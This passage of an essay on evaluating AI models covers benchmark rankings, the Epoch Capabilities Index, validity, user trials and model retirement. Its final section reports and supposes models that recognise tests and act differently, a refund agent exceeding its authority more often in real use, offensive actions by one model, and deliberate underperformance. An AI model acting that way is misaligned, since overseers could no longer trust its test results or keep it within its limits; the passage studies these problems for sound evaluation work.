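These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task, and few people would call that an irrelevant change. When the search had to leave at least half of the answers unchanged, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still reversed order, and one model moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

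For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the researchers ranked the top fifth of models, then added weaker ones chosen to disturb the order. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. But in seven of the eleven, half the list was only two places, because there were only 26 models and the top fifth was about five. The correlation with variety was also weaker, at 0.61. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore much stronger for averages than for win rates.

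In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to benchmarks with many tasks. Rankings on a suite of near-identical tasks would be stable, but the suite would measure little more than one task does.

Averages are unstable because they depend on how the tasks are weighted, but a company can have good reasons for its weights. Suppose it sorts 8,000 messages, answers 1,500 policy questions and issues 500 refunds a month, and an error costs £1, £10 and £40 respectively. Errors would cost £3,620 a month with A and £3,940 with B, so A is the better choice. If the number of refunds doubled, errors would cost £6,020 with A and £5,740 with B, so B would be better. The ranking still depends on the weights, but it changes only when the company's business changes, and no result for C or D can affect it. Someone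 who compares models for the general public has no such costs on which to base the weights.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Averages and win rates are also hard to use when models have taken different tests. Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Psychologists developed *item response theory* to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as *AI Measurement Science* explains. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

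P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its slope, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a slope of 1, it rises to 73% one unit above that point and 88% two units above. The Bradley–Terry formula behind Arena's ratings has the same shape, except that there a model's opponent is another model instead of a question.

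Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance. Software estimates them together by looking for the values that best explain all the observed scores.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls the procedure "stitching". The table shows why stitching is needed. Epoch AI published these results with an earlier version of the index, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. A dash means the data include no score.

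| Model | Index | GSM8K (school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (very hard problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

None of the three tests could be used to compare all four models. GSM8K was nearly too easy for GPT-4, and FrontierMath was too hard for anything much weaker than GPT-5. But GPT-4 was tested on both GSM8K and the competition problems, and GPT-5 on both the competition problems and FrontierMath. With enough overlaps like these across many models, researchers can work out how much harder each benchmark is than the others.

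Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's index value, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but only over a narrow range.

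Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so the position of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets a value only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustments such as correcting for guessing. The calculation doesn't use release dates or model sizes.

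### The index in November 2026

In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. Later that month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models were Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with roughly equal scores.

Only differences between values are meaningful, so it is wrong to call a model at 174 "16% better" than GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the leading value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are about four months of progress. If the weaker of two models scores 50% on a benchmark, a model five points ahead has an expected score of 60% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope, and 74% if it has ARC-AGI's. On ARC-AGI itself, the formula gives both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra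 more than 99%. Epoch AI also notes that when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

Small differences on the index mean little. In September, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, with a 90% interval of 158.9 to 164.7, so its half-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the uncertainty. A model's score also depends partly on other models' results, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee first analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points lower than in November.

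The new fit complicates comparisons with older forecasts. The September trend implied a top score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, but some of the difference from 168 may come from the new fit. Developers can also tune models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

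### One general ability or several

The index gives each model a single ability score, much like an IQ score. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some of the remaining disagreement between benchmarks arises because models differ in how much they have practised for each test. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave all models the same training before each test, benchmarks agreed much more closely on the ranking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that estimated ability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation did not use dates. An average of unrelated skills would be less likely to rise so regularly.

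But models with the same index value can have very different skills. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 all had a value of about 138.6, but they scored 73%, 64% and 40% on the competition problems. Epoch AI now publishes separate values for some fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and had a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company using these values would choose Fable 5.1 for coding and GPT-6 Astra for mathematics, though gaps of three points are close to the usual margin of error.

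A general factor may also reflect something other than ability. Across children of different ages, reading and arithmetic scores rise together because older children have had more schooling. Kearns (February 2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size has a similar effect on language models' scores. (*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.) Larger models do better on nearly everything, so scores rise and fall together across a leaderboard even if, among models of equal size, skill at one task has little to do with skill at another.

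Kearns compares two existing ways of finding the abilities behind a set of scores. *Latent factor models*, from psychology, treat each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Because they don't account for the size of the language model, the strongest "ability" they find is mostly a stand-in for size. *Observational scaling laws*, from computer science, compress the scores into a few numbers that are used to predict results on new tasks. These numbers partly fit chance features of the benchmarks and are hard to interpret, because the method doesn't account for measurement error.

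In Kearns's *structured capabilities model*, a language model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some error. Kearns fitted this model, the latent factor model and the scaling-law model to Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The structured model fit the scores better than the latent factor model after accounting for complexity, and it did not have the latent factor model's dominant factor. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

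This is good evidence that several abilities lie behind the scores of open models once size is taken into account. The general factor is still real, and someone picking a model wants to know how good it is, whether or not size is the reason. Size also explains only part of the difference in scores between generations. In Epoch AI's September data, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, has a value of 142, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, has 129. Better data and training must account for much of that difference.

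A single scale also works less well for comparing models with people. On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam (not the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam), people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people and hard for the models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. One number is enough to show that models from 2026 are far ahead of those from 2023. When two models are only a few points apart, their scores on the tasks that matter to the user are more informative.

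## Do test results predict how a general model performs in use?

The company's engineers could expect their trained classifier to do about as well in use as on the 1,000 test messages, because those messages came from the same customers and the classifier did the same job of reading a message and picking a label. Benchmarks for general models seldom match the job so closely. A high score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, is supposed to show knowledge, but the company still has to assume that a more knowledgeable model will serve its customers better.

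Either step can fail. The first depends on the exam's construct validity (whether it measures knowledge). The second depends on its *predictive validity*, which is how well scores forecast a later outcome, such as the share of customers who get the right refund. A test might measure knowledge of consumer law very well but predict that share poorly if most mistakes come from looking up the wrong order.

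Small changes in the setting can also make test results a poor predictor of performance in use. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, give the example of a system that rates the tone of film reviews. It could misread a review of a battery-operated toothbrush, because "runs for a long time" may be a complaint about a film but is praise for the toothbrush. They add that researchers often assume, without saying so, that a better score on one task will carry over to similar tasks.

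### What benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, using keywords, a language model and manual checks, and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts coded the papers using a standard set of questions.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
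|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when papers defined what they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. For example, testers can reasonably disagree about which replies meet a definition of "harmlessness". The limited use of statistics is harder to excuse, because a margin of error takes one line to calculate.

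The percentages are approximate. One expert coded most of the papers alone, and agreement on the 46 papers that two experts coded was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers published no evidence of its validity, but a user then has little reason to rely on it.

Some of the problems come from the source of the questions. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would therefore not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Other problems arise when a test accidentally measures an extra skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, and a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the point.

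Whether that is a flaw depends on the use. Someone measuring medical knowledge should not deduct points for a missing bracket, but the company should, because its software cannot read a label in the wrong format.

### When a person uses the model

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but a chatbot's effect also depends on what people tell it and what they do with its reply. Bean also led a randomised trial of people using chatbots for medical decisions, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible cause and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

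When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations help explain the gap. People often left out symptoms that were in the written description, so the model had less information. In other cases the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the person did not include it in the final answer. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

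The models in the trial were old by the time it was published. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms and state its conclusion more clearly, so the size of the gap may have changed. There is still reason to test people and models together, because users can give even a better model an incomplete description.

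The company could run a small trial of the same kind. It would give one group of customers the chatbot and another the ordinary help page, then ask both groups how long they have to return a pair of shoes. Grading the chatbot's replies would show whether they are right, but only the trial would show whether customers who use it end up knowing the right deadline, and whether more of them do than customers who use the help page.

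### Professional work

Epoch AI, which publishes the index that combines many benchmarks, also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why such a test might produce different results from benchmarks. Designers often build benchmarks to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark.

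In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%, measured against Epoch's standard for its employees. Hong reported the November round, which covered six models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six met the full standard on any task.

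A model can average 82% without finishing any tasks, because one serious fault makes a piece of work unacceptable. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Few benchmarks also test for the kind of faults Epoch found. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

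These are a few tasks at one small research organisation, graded by hand, and the grades may reflect the graders' own taste. Work that falls short can still save time if an employee can repair it quickly, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Still, anyone choosing between the two leaders by their index scores would have missed a 17-point gap, because those scores were tied.

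The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, gives a similar result. It uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the model's work was at least as good on 15.8% of projects for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the index's launch reached 2.5%. Some of the rise comes from better supporting software around the newer models. All three shares are far below the scores that models of this generation reach on most exams, but they are growing fast.

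### The product around the model

To predict how a model will perform in use, a tester also has to test the product people use. This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published an audit of seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers to common voter questions, covering 63 closely fought races.

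Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates differed widely between products. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

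Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI had made the same objection to Full Fact's test of claims in the news.

The objection matters because the same model can give a voter different answers through the two routes. A tester using the developer interface gets the model with whatever instructions and tools they add. The public website adds the provider's own instructions and may add a web search or a link to an official election site. Without a search, the model's answer about a deadline depends on training data that may be years old. Results from the developer interface therefore apply to a business that builds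 its own chatbot on Claude, but not necessarily to someone who uses Claude's website.

The nonprofit says it asked the same questions both ways, which is the right check, but how much this proves depends on the number of questions. With 50 questions each way and an error rate near one in three, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the results could look comparable even if the website made far fewer mistakes.

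An accuracy audit also misses behaviour that nobody thought to grade. NPR, the broadcaster that covered the audit, pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, and four produced a list. An accuracy check would not flag such a list if all its facts were correct.

### A general model in a narrow job

Sorting messages into four categories is narrow enough that the company can use either a general model or a trained classifier. *Context Matters* (2026) illustrates this choice with software that assigns a customer's invoices to the right accounts. A system trained only on old invoices may learn which accounts to use for apples and pears but be unable to place grapes. A general model can identify all three as fruit but has no information about which account this customer uses for fruit. The article recommends adapting a general model, for instance by adding similar past invoices to the prompt.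 It explains why adaptation should help but includes no measurements.

Specialised models have often beaten general ones in controlled comparisons. In 2024, Bucher and Martini compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on several text-sorting tasks, such as identifying emotions and political positions. The fine-tuned models were more accurate on every task, which shows that a small model can beat one with much broader abilities on a narrow task. However, the general models received instructions but no worked examples, and they are now several generations old, so the study does not establish which kind would be more accurate today.

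The company can find out itself because it still has its labelled messages. Suppose a general model sorts the 1,000 test messages as follows. Each row is a correct label and each column is what the model returned.

| Correct label | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Fraud | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing (350) | 330 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Delivery (400) | 6 | 378 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Returns (200) | 5 | 21 | 171 | 0 | 3 |
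| Fraud (50) | 14 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

The model is right on 912 messages, or 91.2%. Suppose the trained classifier is right on 900 of the same messages. Only the general model is right on 56 of them, and only the classifier is right on 44. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10, and the general model's lead is just 12, so the company has no good reason to prefer either on accuracy.

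The table of errors is more useful than the total. It shows that 14 of the 50 fraud reports went to the billing team, probably because customers wrote about a payment they did not recognise. The engineers can add a line to the prompt saying that such messages are fraud reports. With the classifier, they would have to collect more labelled fraud reports and retrain it. In either case they need new messages to test the change, because they chose it by looking at these.

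This follows the older method, with messages from the company's own customers, labels from its own staff, a table of errors and a final test on unseen items. It works again because the job has a fixed set of right answers. Last month's private messages are also unlikely to be in the model's training data, unless the company has already sent them to the provider.

The general model needs some extra checks. One is the count of invalid labels in the table's last column, since a classifier never returns an invalid label. The engineers should also run the test several times, because the same message may get a different label each time. They should include messages that contain instructions, such as "mark this as urgent fraud", since a general model may follow instructions that a classifier would process like any other text. They should save the exact prompt, settings and model version with the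 score, because the score applies only to that combination.

If the model also writes replies, the company must test those separately, for example for invented refund rules.

### How results age

The classifier is a file on the company's own computers, and it will give the same outputs for the same messages next year. Its accuracy can fall only if the messages change. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can alter or withdraw it.

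Models are often withdrawn. Sarkar named fifteen models for a test in early summer 2026, and by 17 August, about ten weeks after the measurements ended, ten of them were no longer available. Sarkar could still redo much of the analysis from the surviving raw outputs, but nobody could put new questions to the missing models.

Much of the research literature faces the same risk. According to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), nearly half of the papers on language processing published since 2023 use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of specific models. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within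 two years. Only 2.9% involved a model that was already gone at publication, so other researchers usually have a little time to repeat the work. They recommend models with downloadable weights for work that must stay repeatable.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references, tested two Anthropic models in May and again in September with identical names, prompts and settings. One model led by 0.3 points in May, and the other by 0.3 points in September. A gap that small may be chance, and the researchers declined to rank the two. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found a much larger change in one developer interface, whose results completely reversed between tests two months apart.

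Test results can also become outdated as the world changes. The language models tested in *HALLMARK* wrongly flagged far more genuine references as invented when the papers dated from 2024 and 2025 than when they dated from 2021 to 2023. Newer papers are probably rarer in the training data, and a model can easily mistake an unfamiliar title for an invented one. Measuring only the share of invented references caught would have shown an improvement, because the models flagged almost all the newer references, genuine or invented.

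Publishing test results adds a delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and calculated the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 474 days. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. The sample leans towards medicine, where journals can be slow to publish.

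Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The paper tested GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Turner advises researchers to post results before peer review, but this would help less than one might expect. Gabashvili found that, among journal articles published after the release of a successor to the model they tested, 80.6% had reached the journal when that model was already superseded. Most of the delay came from the research itself or from the choice of an old model.

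An old finding may still be true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested this by repeating 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

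By that rule, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned plain failures, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. In a 2023 study, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference.

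Findings about preferences and judgment, including warnings about model judges, lasted longer than warnings about arithmetic. Model judges' tendency to favour their own answers grew stronger, while their preference for long answers weakened.

The study may overstate how much models have improved in general. The researchers reused the original prompts, some of which had become famous, so developers may have trained models on those questions. A model that counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly could still fail on another word. The trends also describe models as a group, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire even though the effect remains strong in some of them. The company therefore cannot assume that its own model does not show the effect.

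To watch for both kinds of change, the company can run the model each month on the same 1,000 labelled messages and on 200 new ones. If the score on the old set falls by more than chance can explain, the model has changed. If only the score on the new set falls, the messages have changed, perhaps because customers have started asking about a service that the prompt does not mention.

### When a model recognises the test

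Unlike a classifier, a general model can behave differently because it is being tested. It may detect that a situation looks artificial from details such as a customer called "Test User" or an order system with only three orders. It could have learned what tests look like from the many benchmarks and discussions of AI testing in its training data.

To measure whether models can tell tests from real use, Needham and colleagues in 2025 collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it considers the question unprompted.

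Researchers can also count remarks such as "this may be a test" in a model's written reasoning. This count is a minimum, since a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing how real the situation seems and checking whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with the edited transcript of Claude Mythos 5 described earlier. The edit did not stop the model's offensive actions, so recognising a test does not always determine what a model does.

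When Anthropic weakened the internal signals that accompany Claude Sonnet 4.5's thoughts of being tested, unwanted behaviour increased somewhat in some of the tests. Such experiments are hard to interpret because altering a model's internal signals may affect more than its recognition of the test.

Test results can be misleading even if a model recognises only some of the test cases as tests. Suppose the company's refund agent exceeds its authority in 1% of the cases it believes are tests and 10% of the cases it believes are real. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it mistakes only 5% of real cases for tests, its rate in use will be about 9.6%. Running more test cases would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise.

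This matters most for tests of safety and staying within limits, where a model may have learned in training that testers reward caution. It matters less for sorting messages or solving equations, because a model that can do these things has little reason to do them differently in a test. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of ability, but the company's job gives it no obvious reason to.

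Realistic test cases, such as copies of actual complaints with the names changed, reduce the problem. The company can also check the agent's work in real use. If staff review 300 randomly chosen refunds and find none in which the agent exceeded its authority, the company can be 95% confident that the agent does so in less than about 1% of refunds, because a 1% rate would produce at least one case in 300 about 95% of the time. The agent may still mistake some of its ordinary work for a test, but this does not bias the estimate, because the reviewed refunds are a random sample of the work the company wants to know about.
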